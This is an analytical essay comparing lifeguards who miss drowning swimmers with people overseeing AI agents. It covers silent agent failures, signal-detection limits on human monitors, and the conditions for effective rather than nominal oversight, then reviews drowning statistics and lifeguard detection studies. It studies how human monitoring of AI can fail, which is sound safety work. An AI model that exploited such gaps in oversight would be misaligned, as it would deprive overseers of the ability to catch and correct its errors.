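# Why People Drown While Lifeguards Watch, and What That Suggests About Human Oversight of AI

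## What does the lifeguard comparison claim about human oversight of AI?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The lifeguard comparison is an argument about how much protection such oversight gives. It starts from the fact that people sometimes drown in swimming pools while trained lifeguards are on duty.

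In one case, 72-year-old Choi Kan-choi collided with another swimmer at the Kwun Tong public pool in Hong Kong on July 16, 2017, and sank in water 1.2 metres deep. Between 100 and 200 people were using the pool, and none of the four lifeguards on duty noticed her. Another swimmer found her after 15 minutes, and she died nine days later. According to The Standard's *Coroner calls for review mechanism on accidents*, the coroner believed that a brain haemorrhage preceded the collision and left Choi unable to recover after choking on water. A faster rescue might therefore not have saved her, but the haemorrhage does not explain why four guards missed her for 15 minutes.

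Schwebel, Jones and colleagues (2010), in *Lifeguards*, concede that a drowning in a guarded pool "seems implausible" on the surface. They then describe the lifeguard's job as sitting for long hours, often in the heat, and watching for an event that almost never happens.

### From presence to rescue

People can drown with lifeguards on duty because being present, looking, recognising trouble and acting in time are separate steps. At Kwun Tong, the failures came early in this sequence. One guard felt sick and had gone to the bathroom with the manager's permission, and another was late because of other official duties. A third felt dizzy but had not reported it, and was standing beside a lookout post. The guard at the remaining post said the accident happened in a blind spot.

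Even a healthy guard at the right post does not watch the water all the time. Schwebel and colleagues cite an observational study in which lifeguards attended to their assigned area 91% of the time. A guard can also look straight at a drowning swimmer and not recognize what is happening. In passive drowning, the person sinks or floats without struggling and can look like someone resting or holding their breath.

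A lifeguard must also act in time. WIRH's *Incident Report*, from a website that records accidents in water, covers a 2001 inquest in Scarborough, England, into the death of a swimmer who had an epileptic seizure in a pool. The inquest heard that a lifeguard with eight days' experience at first ignored warnings that the swimmer was on the bottom. Even prompt action does not guarantee survival. The Lifesaving Society describes a 2009 death in Edmonton, Canada, in which the guard saw the swimmer's arms stop moving and dived in after what the guard estimated was 15 seconds.

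A rescue requires all four steps to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeded 95% of the time (an invented figure) once the step before it had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Almost one emergency in five would end without a timely rescue by the guard, even though each step rarely fails. Hiring a lifeguard addresses only the first step.

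### AI agents and silent failures

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a user, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. Passi and Singh (2026) describe its parts in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, interprets the goal and plans the steps. An action layer connects the model to files, web browsers, databases and other services so that it can carry out the plan. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to add a payment page to a website. The agent selects the files to change, edits them, runs some tests and reports that the work is complete. The user has delegated the choice of method as well as the work, and the agent can make errors when it interprets the goal, plans the steps or carries them out.

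An overseer can approve actions one at a time, as when the agent pauses before deleting a file, or watch the run through a live plan or a scrolling log. Many users wait until the end and review the result, sometimes with the trace, the record of the steps the agent took. Users can also set limits beforehand, such as which folders the agent may open, a practice that Passi and Singh call steering. Even one question can produce a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

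A silent failure produces no obvious sign, such as an alarm or error message, when it happens. Passive drowning is one example. In software, a silent failure is typically an output that looks finished and correct. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. A logging bug saved an error page among the material that a language model was due to summarise. The model turned it into an industry analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system delivered this to the user as a routine digest. Every automated test passed. Wu documented 22 silent incidents in about eight weeks, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. They all come from one system, and Wu selected them because they were silent, so they don't show how common silent failures are.

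Many silent failures are mundane. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. They confirmed 91 failures in which a tool call appears to succeed but information or functions are missing, and neither the agent nor the user is notified. Missing data was among the most frequent problems. A search that returns half of the relevant records can look just like a complete one to the person reading the result.

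Users can still notice a silent failure. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts failures in conversations by the user's reaction, and counts a failure as invisible if the user did not catch it or respond to it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, sort failures by the sign available to the user. In their experiment, a coding agent sometimes produced faulty programs, only some of which failed the checks participants had to run. Participants could still catch a fault that passed the checks by reading the code closely or trying a well-chosen input, though whether people do so has to be tested by experiment.

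### Misses, false alarms and the threshold for acting

A miss is a real failure that the watcher does not report, and a false alarm is a report when nothing is wrong. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain how the two are linked using signal detection theory, a model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Each situation gives the watcher some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Real failures give more evidence on average, but the ranges overlap, so a child playing at holding their breath may look worse than a child in trouble. The watcher acts when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from real failures and from normal situations.

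The table uses invented numbers for a watcher who judges 1,000 situations, of which 10 are real failures.

| When the watcher acts | Failures caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly sure | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| On moderate suspicion | 7 | 3 | 66 |
| At the slightest doubt | 9 | 1 | 240 |

The watcher sees equally well in all three rows, with a sensitivity of 2, meaning that the two averages are two standard deviations apart. Only the threshold changes. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. To reduce one without increasing the other, the watcher needs better evidence or better training. If sensitivity rose to 3, for example, the watcher could catch 9 failures, rather than the middle row's 7, with the same 66 false alarms.

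The right threshold for stepping in depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A lifeguard who swims out unnecessarily loses a little time and leaves part of the pool less well watched, which matters little compared with a death. The overseer of an AI agent has a stronger reason to hold back, because every needless stop uses up time the agent was supposed to save. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action.

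Skinner and Giesbrecht also warn against judging a watcher by the share of failures caught. That share can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling failures from normal events, or because the watcher now requires more evidence before acting. In signal detection theory, the first change leads to more false alarms and the second to fewer, so false alarms help to show which has happened. *Coexisting with sharks* applies the theory to lifeguards looking for artificial stand-ins for sharks, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

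A correct report can still come too late. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the point at which the harm cannot be undone. For a drowning person, it lasts minutes at most. For an AI agent, it varies widely. A user can correct a false news digest the next day, but a deleted file with no backup may be impossible to recover even moments later. Passi and Singh point out that small early errors can compound during a run, so a review at the end may find a mistake that was easy to fix an hour earlier. An approval prompt lets a person check an action before it happens, which helps if that person can tell what the action will do.

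### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person has the job of supervising but lacks the knowledge, view, time or power to catch and stop failures. It is effective when people notice failures and stop them early enough to help. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems that include humans only to "check a box", with no real room for their judgment. They treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight. The JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, similarly argues that the EU's AI Act and a Californian legislative proposal call for a human overseer without ensuring that person can do the work.

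Nominal oversight can be hard to spot, even for the overseer. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separately measure how carefully people believe they checked, what checking they visibly did, and whether they found and fixed the fault. A person can score well on the first two measures and still submit a broken program.

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight of agents:

- *Knowledge*: the overseer understands what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and which controls exist.
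- *Observation*: the overseer can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as the final output.
- *Control*: the overseer can direct the agent, for instance by restricting its access to data or forbidding certain actions.
- *Timely intervention*: the overseer can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. The Scarborough lifeguard said a wave machine had made the water cloudy. If so, the guard was in a similar position, free to dive in but unable to see the bottom.

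In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly gave overseers means of intervention, and at times control, but neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. Their framework, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, is a credible account of what overseers need, but nobody has yet shown that meeting all four conditions reduces misses to a given level. Gaube and colleagues give a similar list: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must detect and interpret them, and there must be a workable intervention that the overseer can carry out. The two lists are not fully independent, because both works draw on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz and colleagues (2024). Sterz and colleagues also note that human operators have caught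 errors by automated systems, so the task is difficult but not hopeless.

### An argument by analogy

It is unclear who first compared AI overseers with lifeguards. In 2010, Schwebel and colleagues made a similar comparison, between lifeguards and airport staff who screen baggage for explosives, but they did not discuss AI. Gaube and colleagues, writing about AI, look for precedents in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

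The comparison is that lifeguards and AI overseers both watch for rare problems that may be hard to notice, and both have limited time to respond. Lifeguards sometimes miss these problems, so AI overseers probably do too. This argument is only as strong as the similarity between the causes of the misses in the two jobs. If lifeguards miss swimmers mainly because of glare and crowded water, the conclusion hardly applies to a person reading a log at a desk. It applies much better if the cause is a general human weakness at noticing rare events during a monotonous task. Each half of the comparison needs its own evidence, because drowning records cannot establish how often people overlook an AI agent's mistakes, and experiments with coding agents have no bearing on swimming pools.

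## How often do people drown with a lifeguard on duty, and do lifeguards save lives?

The best available count of deaths at guarded pools in the United States comes from news reports. For *Fatalities in swimming pools with lifeguards* (2011), Pelletier and Gilchrist of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) searched two media databases for deaths between 2000 and 2008 in pools with at least one lifeguard. They added details from other internet searches and death certificates. They found 140 deaths in 37 states, or about 16 a year.

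Of those who died, 109 (78%) were children and 93 (66%) were male. African Americans made up 44% of those whose race was known. Municipal pools accounted for 38% of the deaths, community organisations for 15% and schools for 14%. Extreme crowding does not seem to explain most of the cases, because the median was 13 swimmers per lifeguard, compared with 25 to 50 at Kwun Tong.

Other swimmers and bystanders noticed the victim first twice as often as lifeguards did. This suggests that most of these deaths began with a guard failing to notice the victim, rather than with a slow or clumsy rescue. When a guard notices first, the swimmer usually survives and the case never enters a study of deaths, so this comparison does not show that swimmers watch better than guards.

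### The disputed count

Schwebel and colleagues repeat a claim that roughly a third of US drowning deaths, over 500 a year, happen at guarded pools. That is more than 30 times the rate Pelletier and Gilchrist found. Their source is an industry web alert from a company called the Redwoods Group about a teenager's death at a YMCA, and Schwebel and colleagues do not explain how the figure was calculated.

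The two parts of the claim are inconsistent. If 500 deaths were a third of the total, about 1,500 people would drown in the US each year. *Lifeguard Effectiveness* (Branche and Stewart, 2001), a report by a working group the CDC convened, puts the total at about 4,000.

Counts of child drownings make the claim even less plausible. According to Safe Kids Worldwide's *Dangerous Waters* (2016), an average of 343 people under 18 drowned each year between 2005 and 2014 in all US pools, including backyard pools. If 500 people a year died in guarded pools and 78% of them were children, as in Pelletier and Gilchrist's cases, guarded pools alone would account for 390 child deaths a year, which is more than the average for all pools.

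The same data suggest that at most roughly 45 children a year drown in guarded pools. Local teams that review child deaths recorded who owned the pool in many of these cases, and 13% of the deaths were in public pools, which would be about 45 of the 343 deaths a year. That category includes hotels and apartment complexes, which often have no lifeguard. The number of adults is less certain, because newspapers may cover children's deaths more readily. But for the total to reach 500, about 455 adults would have to die in guarded pools each year, and Pelletier and Gilchrist found 31 in nine years.

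More recent figures are similar. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2025) counted an average of 357 deaths a year among children under 15 in pools and spas from 2020 to 2022. Where the location was known, 85% were at homes. CPSC later reported 379 deaths for 2023.

*A descriptive study of fatal drownings among children and adolescents* (Bista and Michaels, 2025) used a national database that tracks whether a lifeguard was present. It contained 7,539 drownings of people under 20 between 2004 and 2020. A lifeguard was present in 159 cases, or 4.7% of those where presence or absence was recorded. These cases include drownings at lakes and beaches as well as pools. The share was 1.8% for children aged one to four, who mostly drown in private pools, and 9.3% for those aged 10 to 14.

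The database is incomplete because reporting is voluntary. It received reports of about 443 drownings a year, while Bista and Michaels cite a national estimate of 1,056. Scaling up for both the unreported deaths and the missing answers gives about 30 deaths a year with a lifeguard present. This estimate is crude because the reported cases are not a representative sample, but it again points to tens of deaths rather than hundreds.

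Pelletier and Gilchrist's count of 140 deaths should therefore be read as a minimum. *Drownings in Pools with Lifeguards on Duty* (Bella, 2019) reports that they believed the true number was higher because the media do not cover every drowning. Their study is good evidence that such deaths occur and useful evidence about who dies and where. There is no known method for how the figure of 500 was produced, and it conflicts with better data, so it should not be used.

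Death counts also leave out survivors, some of whom have lasting injuries. Bella cites an estimate that for every child under 15 who drowns, two more are hospitalized and another two go home after emergency treatment.

### The lifeguards' own figures

The best-known evidence that lifeguards work is an estimate by the United States Lifesaving Association (USLA), the professional association of beach lifeguards, that the chance of drowning at a guarded beach is less than one in 18 million. This is a risk per visit, because USLA compared ten years of drownings in guarded areas with estimated beach attendance, which counts a person once for each visit. Branche and Stewart, who cite the estimate, explain this method in a footnote but at one point describe the figure as a yearly risk. For someone who goes to the beach 50 times a year, the estimate implies a yearly risk of about one in 360,000.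 The risk per swim is higher than the risk per visit, because attendance includes people who never enter the water.

The data come from the lifeguard agencies themselves, and USLA's president co-wrote the working group report. Drownings are hard to hide, but attendance is an estimate, and overestimating it makes a beach look safer. USLA's *American Lifeguard Rescue and Drowning Statistics for Beaches* still gives one in 18 million and attributes it to the last ten years of reports, although the same number appeared in 2001.

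The estimate also has no comparison group because, as Branche and Stewart acknowledge, no central system records drownings at unguarded beaches. As a partial substitute, they report that more than three-quarters of the drownings USLA recorded at its sites from 1988 to 1997 happened when the beaches were unguarded. The risk per visit was higher without guards unless at least three-quarters of visits were also at those times. If, hypothetically, one visit in ten was at an unguarded time, the risk was 27 times higher. Some of that difference would have other causes, since people who swim after hours may be drunk or swimming in the dark.

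The death rate at waterparks is similar. *Development of In-Water Intervention (IWI) in a Lifeguard Protocol* (Hunsucker and Davison, 2010) analysed rescue reports from guarded waterparks, mostly in the US, between 1999 and 2009. The parks had about 63.8 million visits and four deaths, or about one death per 16 million visits. Hunsucker and Davison worked for the company that certified the lifeguards.

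They conclude that the parks' death rate was about 1% of the rate for all US pools, but the waterpark rate (0.0063 per 100,000) is per visit, while the national rate (0.62 per 100,000) is per resident per year. If the average resident went to a pool ten times a year (again an invented figure), the national rate would be 0.062 per 100,000 visits, and the waterparks' rate would be 10% of that. The two rates would be equal at about 98 visits per resident per year. The average American surely goes to a pool less often than that, so the waterparks probably were safer, though by much less than a factor of 100.

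### What a rescue is worth

Lifeguards also cite their rescues as evidence that they save lives. USLA's data show one drowning for every 2,004 rescues at beaches with guards on duty in the 1960s, and one for every 4,832 in the 1990s. Guards may have become better at saving people. They may also have started helping swimmers earlier or recording minor assists as rescues, either of which would raise the number of rescues without necessarily saving anyone who would otherwise have died.

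A small survey shows how much the ratio depends on which rescues people report. *Lifeguard Rescue Survey* (Fielding, 2009) collected reports from lifeguards between July and December 2009. The victim drowned in four of the 55 open-water rescues (7.27%) and one of the 317 pool rescues (0.32%). The open-water death rate, about one in 14, is hundreds of times higher than USLA's one in 4,832. Lifeguards may have been more likely to fill in a survey form after a serious incident.

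Estimating how many lives lifeguards save requires knowing what share of rescued swimmers would have died without help. Branche and Stewart use 1% as an illustration. On that assumption, guards in the 1990s saved about 48 people for every one who drowned, compared with 20 in the 1960s. The cost table in their report uses shares from 1% to 36%, and at 36% the 1990s figure would be about 1,740. They give no measurement that shows which share is right.

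Lifeguards would save many lives even if only a very small share of the people they rescue would otherwise have died. USLA's agencies recorded about 77,000 rescues in 1997. If only one in 1,000 of those swimmers would otherwise have died, guards saved 77 lives that year. The true share is unlikely to be close to zero, since many beach rescues involve people caught in currents. The rescue records are therefore better evidence that lifeguards save lives than of how many they save.

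### Beaches that lost or gained lifeguards

Branche and Stewart also describe four beaches where the level of protection changed:

- *American Beach, Florida*: the county removed the lifeguards in 1989 to save money. On Memorial Day 1990, five people drowned in rip currents and 20 nearly did. The county brought the guards back, and nobody drowned in the next eight years.
- *Keawaula Beach, Hawaii*: two people drowned and 40 nearly drowned from 1985 to 1991. Guards arrived in January 1992, and no drownings followed.
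- *Ocean Beach, San Francisco*: the National Park Service gradually withdrew its occasional patrols in the early 1990s. Seven people drowned in the late spring and early summer of 1998. On-site guards started before the summer of 1999, and no drownings followed.
- *Ocean Beach, San Diego*: 13 people drowned in a single day in 1918, when about 5,000 people were at the beach. The city then founded a lifeguard service. Its main guarded beaches now have about 15 million visits and over 7,000 rescues a year, with at most one drowning a year on average in guarded areas.

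These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the four beaches got their guards just after a disaster. Drownings vary a lot from year to year, so an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing changes, an effect called regression to the mean. In San Francisco, the seven deaths in 1998 exceeded the total for the previous six years, so the beach had averaged one death a year or fewer, and for most of that time it had no regular patrols. Fewer deaths in 1999 would have been likely even without the new guards.

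Keawaula avoids this problem because no single disaster preceded the change, but its numbers are tiny. If the guards had made no difference and drownings had continued independently at the old rate of two every seven years, there would still have been about a 14% chance of seeing none in the next seven years. The 40 near-drownings would allow a stronger test, but the report does not give the number that occurred after the guards arrived.

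The working group chose these beaches to illustrate what lifeguards can do. Cases chosen this way tend to exaggerate the effect, because a beach that lost its guards and had no drownings would make a poor illustration and attract little news coverage. Branche and Stewart caution that geography, environmental conditions and demographics may also have played a part.

Drownings can also fall for reasons unrelated to lifeguards. The US Army Corps of Engineers runs lakes in 43 states and assigns no lifeguards to them. An average of 330 swimmers a year drowned there from 1971 to 1987, and 183 a year from 1988 to 1998. The Corps had introduced new design rules for its beaches, such as gentle slopes and a ban on diving platforms, and it ran safety campaigns. Drownings across the country also fell, from about 6,300 in 1981 to about 4,000 in 1998. If the Corps had hired lifeguards in 1988, the whole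 decline would have looked like their effect in a before-and-after comparison.

Few controlled studies have compared similar beaches or pools with and without lifeguards over the same period. *Coastal drowning*, a 2021 review, found that evaluation of prevention efforts was "largely missing from the field". Withdrawing guards from randomly chosen beaches would be hard to defend ethically, but when a region adds guards in stages, researchers could compare the beaches that get them earlier with those that get them later.

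The existing comparisons are too small or too selective to show whether lifeguards save lives. *Childhood Injuries in Singapore* reports that in one study, every child who had an accident in a pool with a lifeguard survived. But the study had only 38 cases, about 20 of them in pools, and only about two of the children in the pool cases died. In *10 Year Drowning Study*, an older study of child submersions, 42% of the victims under lifeguard supervision died. Neither figure measures how well lifeguards perform, because a child whom a lifeguard pulls out after a few seconds may need no medical care and never enter the records.

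### Why deaths under supervision do not measure its value

Suppose 1,000 swimmers get into serious trouble at guarded pools and lifeguards rescue 99% of them in time. The other ten die, all with a lifeguard on duty. An investigator who looked only at the deaths would find that supervision had failed every time. The table compares this case with two other hypothetical cases that have the same number of deaths.

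| Pools | Serious emergencies | Stopped by guards | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards who stop 99% | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Guards who stop 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Guards who stop none | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The number of deaths equals the number of emergencies multiplied by the share that guards fail to stop, so we cannot calculate that share without knowing both the number of deaths and the number of emergencies. Likewise, in AI oversight, we cannot tell from a list of errors that a human reviewer missed whether the reviewer catches 99% of errors or none.

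Guards who stop 990 emergencies save fewer than 990 lives, because some of the swimmers would have recovered alone or with help from a friend. If 300 of the 1,000 would have died without a guard, the guards saved 290. The table also leaves out any emergencies that guards prevented, for instance by warning swimmers away from a current.

Statistics on where people drown can mislead in a similar way. *Characteristics of aquatic rescues undertaken by bystanders in Australia* notes that lifeguards patrol only about 4% of Australia's 11,000 or so beaches. In 2016/17, 74% of the country's 116 coastal drowning deaths happened more than a kilometre from the nearest lifeguard service, and the other 26% happened within a kilometre. Most people probably swim at patrolled beaches, which could explain why so many deaths happened near so few services, and some of those deaths may have occurred outside patrol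 hours or beyond the flags. Without knowing how many people swam in each place, we can't tell from these percentages whether patrols help.

To measure how much lifeguards reduce drowning, researchers would need to compare drownings per hour spent in the water with and without guards, at places with similar swimmers and hazards. To measure how well guards notice trouble, they would need to divide by the number of real emergencies that occurred while guards were watching, rather than by hours in the water. That count must include emergencies that another swimmer ended or that resolved without help, and each record should state who noticed first and how long it took.

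Hunsucker and Davison's waterpark data come closest to the second measure. Lifeguards made about 56,000 rescues, and in 32 cases the swimmer had stopped breathing. Twenty-eight of these swimmers resumed breathing and survived. In two of the four deaths, the lifeguard had not seen the victim. If only the 32 cases count as real emergencies, guards missed two of 32, or about 6%. If every rescue counts, they missed about one in 28,000. The true rate could be above 6%, because the data would not show a swimmer whom the guard overlooked and a parent pulled out.

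## Why can a lifeguard look at a drowning person and not notice?

Death records show that lifeguards sometimes fail to notice that a swimmer is drowning, but the records rarely include the reason. The guard may have been looking elsewhere, the water may have hidden the swimmer, or the guard may have looked straight at the swimmer and seen nothing wrong. The cause matters for the comparison with AI oversight.

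### Why drowning is often quiet

In 1974 Frank Pia, a lifeguard at Orchard Beach in New York, described what is now known as the instinctive drowning response, which is much less conspicuous than the shouting and waving many people expect from a drowning person. *Drowning Doesn't Look Like Drowning* (Vittone, 2013) sets out his account.

The drowning response begins when a person can no longer keep their mouth above the water. The mouth sinks, comes up briefly and sinks again. While it is up, the person has time to breathe out and in, but not to call for help. Shouting would also use up air that helps the body float.

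A drowning person cannot wave for help. They stretch their arms out to the sides and press down on the water to lift their mouth clear, and raising an arm would put their head back under. Pia told Good Morning America in 2010 that waving in deep water takes a swimming or floating skill that a drowning person, by definition, lacks. According to Pia, the arm movements are involuntary, so the person also cannot reach for a rope or move towards a rescuer. The body stays upright, without a useful kick, and goes under after 20 to 60 seconds.

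From the side of a pool or the deck of a boat, a drowning person can look like someone treading water and gazing upwards. Pia distinguishes drowning from aquatic distress, in which a swimmer can still shout, thrash about and grab a rope. A person who shouts may be in real danger, but a drowning person may never have shouted or thrashed first.

Many lifeguard manuals have adopted Pia's account, although it rests on one lifeguard's observations, at one beach, of 13 people who had all entered water beyond their depth. *Effective Lifeguard Scanning* (Langendorfer, Pia and Beale-Tawfeeq, 2022) still presents it as the usual form of drowning, but this is not independent confirmation because Pia co-wrote the review.

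### Testing Pia's account on video

Security cameras have since made a broader test possible. Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens (2020), in *The Visible Behaviour of Drowning Persons*, gathered publicly available videos and asked 20 water-safety experts to analyse them at a conference in Durban, South Africa. The experts took detailed measurements for 24 people. The researchers also classified the behaviour of a larger group of 52, with these results:

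| Behaviour | People |
|---|---|
| "Backward water milling": arms out to the sides, rotating hard backwards, with clear splashes | 19 |
| Instinctive drowning response, including three people who seemed to climb a ladder | 9 |
| Distress | 6 |
| None of these | 18 |

Nobody waved for help, as Pia's account predicts. Nobody seemed to shout either, but this is weaker evidence because the experts watched with the sound off. The rest of the account fits less well. Only nine of the 52 people (17%) showed the instinctive drowning response, and the most common behaviour involved obvious splashing, which Vittone describes as rare. Someone who has learned to look only for Pia's pattern could miss many of these people.

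The time available also varied more than Pia's range of 20 to 60 seconds. Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens could measure the time from first trouble to final disappearance for only three people, and the times were 6, 94 and 95 seconds. For four people, they could measure the length of a visible struggle that no rescuer ended, which ranged from 76 to 96 seconds. Five of the 52 people disappeared as soon as they entered the water and showed no struggle.

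The researchers conclude that there is "ample time" to recognise a drowning person. A guard who scans the whole pool every 10 seconds would have about nine chances to notice a 90-second struggle, but might have none to notice a six-second one.

These proportions may not hold for drownings in general. Most of the videos came from security cameras at pools, and people may be more likely to publish a video when bystanders failed to react. Still, in 13 cases, people nearby seemed to look at the victim and do nothing, sometimes from less than an arm's length away.

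One child in the videos was tumbling forwards in the water, apparently playing. The movements stayed the same but gradually looked less intentional and then stopped, so a watcher would have seen no clear moment when play turned into drowning. The child floated motionless just below the surface for about three minutes before another visitor lifted them out.

### Struggling and motionless swimmers

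In active drowning, the person struggles to stay afloat. Passive drowning involves no struggle, usually because the person has lost consciousness, for instance after a heart attack, a head injury or a long underwater swim. In *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims*, Laxton and Crundall (2017) tested which kind is easier to spot.

Thirty lifeguards and 30 other people watched 45 video clips. Each clip lasted about 30 seconds and showed three, six or nine volunteers swimming across a pool. In 15 clips a volunteer acted out a struggle, in another 15 a volunteer went limp face down, and in the rest nobody drowned. The acted drownings lasted 11 seconds on average. Participants pressed a key as soon as they saw someone who needed help.

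| | Drownings detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeguards | 94.8% | 3.6 seconds |
| Other participants | 81.6% | 4.5 seconds |
| Active drowning, both groups | 89.7% | 4.2 seconds |
| Passive drowning, both groups | 86.6% | 3.9 seconds |

Participants missed slightly more passive drownings than active ones. They seemed to respond faster to the passive drownings they noticed, but that difference was not statistically significant.

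Laxton and Crundall suggest that noticing a swimmer and judging the swimmer's condition are separate tasks. Flailing arms attract attention even at the edge of a guard's vision. The guard must then decide whether the swimmer is drowning or playing, which takes time because both involve splashing and bobbing. A motionless body attracts little attention, but once the guard looks directly at it, its stillness helps the guard judge the swimmer's condition. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Laxton and Crundall did not track eye movements in this experiment.

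Passive drowning is probably harder to spot in a real leisure pool than in the clips. The volunteers there all swam steadily from side to side, so a still body stood out. At a busy pool, people also stand and chat, float on their backs and compete at holding their breath. Even in the experiment, participants seemed to mistake some ordinary swimming for drowning. In one clip, a swimmer stayed underwater for an unusually long stroke, and 52% of participants pressed the key before the acted drowning had begun. Laxton and Crundall removed that clip and five others with many early responses.

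The lifeguards caught more drownings than the other participants and raised fewer false alarms, so they were not just readier to act. When nobody drowned, they raised a false alarm in about 20% of clips, compared with 37% for the others. A rough calculation from the average detection and false-alarm rates gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 for lifeguards and 1.2 for the others. But the lifeguards' detection rate of about 95% is weak evidence of how they would perform on duty, because the participants knew they were being tested and two-thirds of the clips contained a drowning.

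### How water hides a body on the bottom

A guard who misses the signs at the surface might still see the person underwater, but that is much harder than it sounds. In 2003 the Lifesaving Society began testing whether experienced lifeguards at Canadian pools could see a manikin the size of a small boy on the bottom. Guards could often see the black line of a lane marker but not the manikin lying beside it. In calm water they often had to be within 10 metres to recognise the manikin, and in rough water sometimes within two. The guards were taking part in a test of what they could see, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

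Glare is part of the difficulty. A guard sees the bottom by light that comes up through the surface, but the surface also reflects light from windows and lamps, sometimes brightly enough to hide everything beneath it. According to the Lifesaving Society, this happens when the light source is in front of the guard, so designers can reduce glare by placing lights behind the lifeguard stations.

The reflection gets stronger with distance because the guard sees the water at a shallower angle. For a guard whose eyes are three metres above calm water, the surface reflects about 2% of the light at a point two metres away, 18% at 10 metres and 40% at 20 metres, according to the standard equations for reflection. The Lifesaving Society found that lifeguard stands between 1.8 and 3 metres high did not improve recognition of the manikin, although a higher seat should help a little by making the angle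 steeper.

Ripples can also hide a body. Light bends when it leaves the water. If the surface is flat, the light bends evenly, so a body appears slightly out of place but keeps a recognisable shape. Ripples tilt each patch of the surface differently, which breaks up the image. In the Canadian tests, a single person swimming over the manikin could make it disappear until the waves settled or the guard moved closer. At other times, guards saw a distorted shadow that they could have mistaken for a towel.

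The distortion increases with depth. If a ripple tilts the surface by 10 degrees, the line of sight of someone looking straight down bends by about 2.5 degrees. This shifts the point they see by about 4 centimetres at a depth of one metre, and by 13 centimetres at three metres. Deep water also lets less light reach the bottom and return.

Cameras mounted on lifeguard chairs in 2005 gave similar results, according to Aquatics International's *From the Bottom Up*. In clear water without glare, even slight ripples broke up the image of a child manikin "like jigsaw puzzles". Ripples can also make a motionless person on the bottom seem to move, according to Aquatics International's *Identifying the Problem*, and this can mislead a guard who does see the body.

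The colour of the pool also matters. The Lifesaving Society recommends white walls and floors, because even light blue made its manikin harder to recognise. But that manikin represented a white child, and in the 2005 filming some darker bodies disappeared against white floors, so white paint may help less with darker-skinned swimmers.

These effects may help explain why bystanders often noticed the victim before lifeguards did in Pelletier and Gilchrist's cases. A swimmer with their face in the water looks beneath the ripples and glare, and may be only a metre or two from the body. Some bystanders find a victim by stepping on them.

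The accounts of the Canadian tests and the filming give no sample size or detection rates. In *Ability of Lifeguards to Detect Submerged Manikins in Public Swimming Pool Environments*, Vignac, Lebihain and colleagues (2022) describe a more controlled study, with 108 tests of four lifeguards at two French pools. They controlled the distance, the depth, the guard's position and the number of swimmers. They concluded that fast detection depended on how the guard's perception matched the surroundings, not on the guard's ability alone.

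Laxton and Crundall describe more than 500 tests in which researchers sank a manikin without warning lifeguards on ordinary duty. The guards found it within 30 seconds in 43% of the tests, and in 14% they had still not found it after three minutes. The delays reflect both poor visibility and lapses of attention, and the tests cannot separate the two. Poseidon Technologies, which makes drowning-detection systems, commissioned the tests and so had an interest in the result.

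### Looking in the right place

Page and colleagues (2011) fitted 69 beach lifeguards with eye trackers to find out where they look. The guards watched an animated beach scene with 63 swimmers for 12 minutes. They knew that someone might disappear and that they had to report it and point out where. After 10 minutes, one swimmer sank over five seconds without a struggle.

Each guard watched two versions. In one, the guards had no clue about where to look, and 16% reported the disappearance. In the other, they believed there was a rip current, a strong flow away from the shore, on the right of the scene, and 29% reported it. Page and colleagues also checked whether each guard had looked at the right place during the last 3.5 seconds before the swimmer vanished. WIRH's *How do lifeguards detect a drowning casualty?* (2021) reports that, among guards who had looked there, 42% failed to report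 the disappearance without the clue and 40% failed with it.

The published percentages imply the following numbers of guards:

| | No clue | Rip current on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the right place and reported it | 7 | 15 |
| Looked at the right place but did not report it | 5 | 10 |
| Reported it without looking directly | 4 | 5 |
| Neither looked nor reported it | 53 | 39 |

Most guards who missed the disappearance were not looking at the right place at the end. The clue seems to have helped by directing their eyes, since the number who looked there rose from 12 to 25. It did not make those who looked any better at noticing the disappearance, and about four in ten of them still failed to report it. Some guards reported it without looking directly, presumably using peripheral vision.

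The improvement with the clue was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The swimmer also sank in a different position in each version, so the clue may not explain the whole difference.

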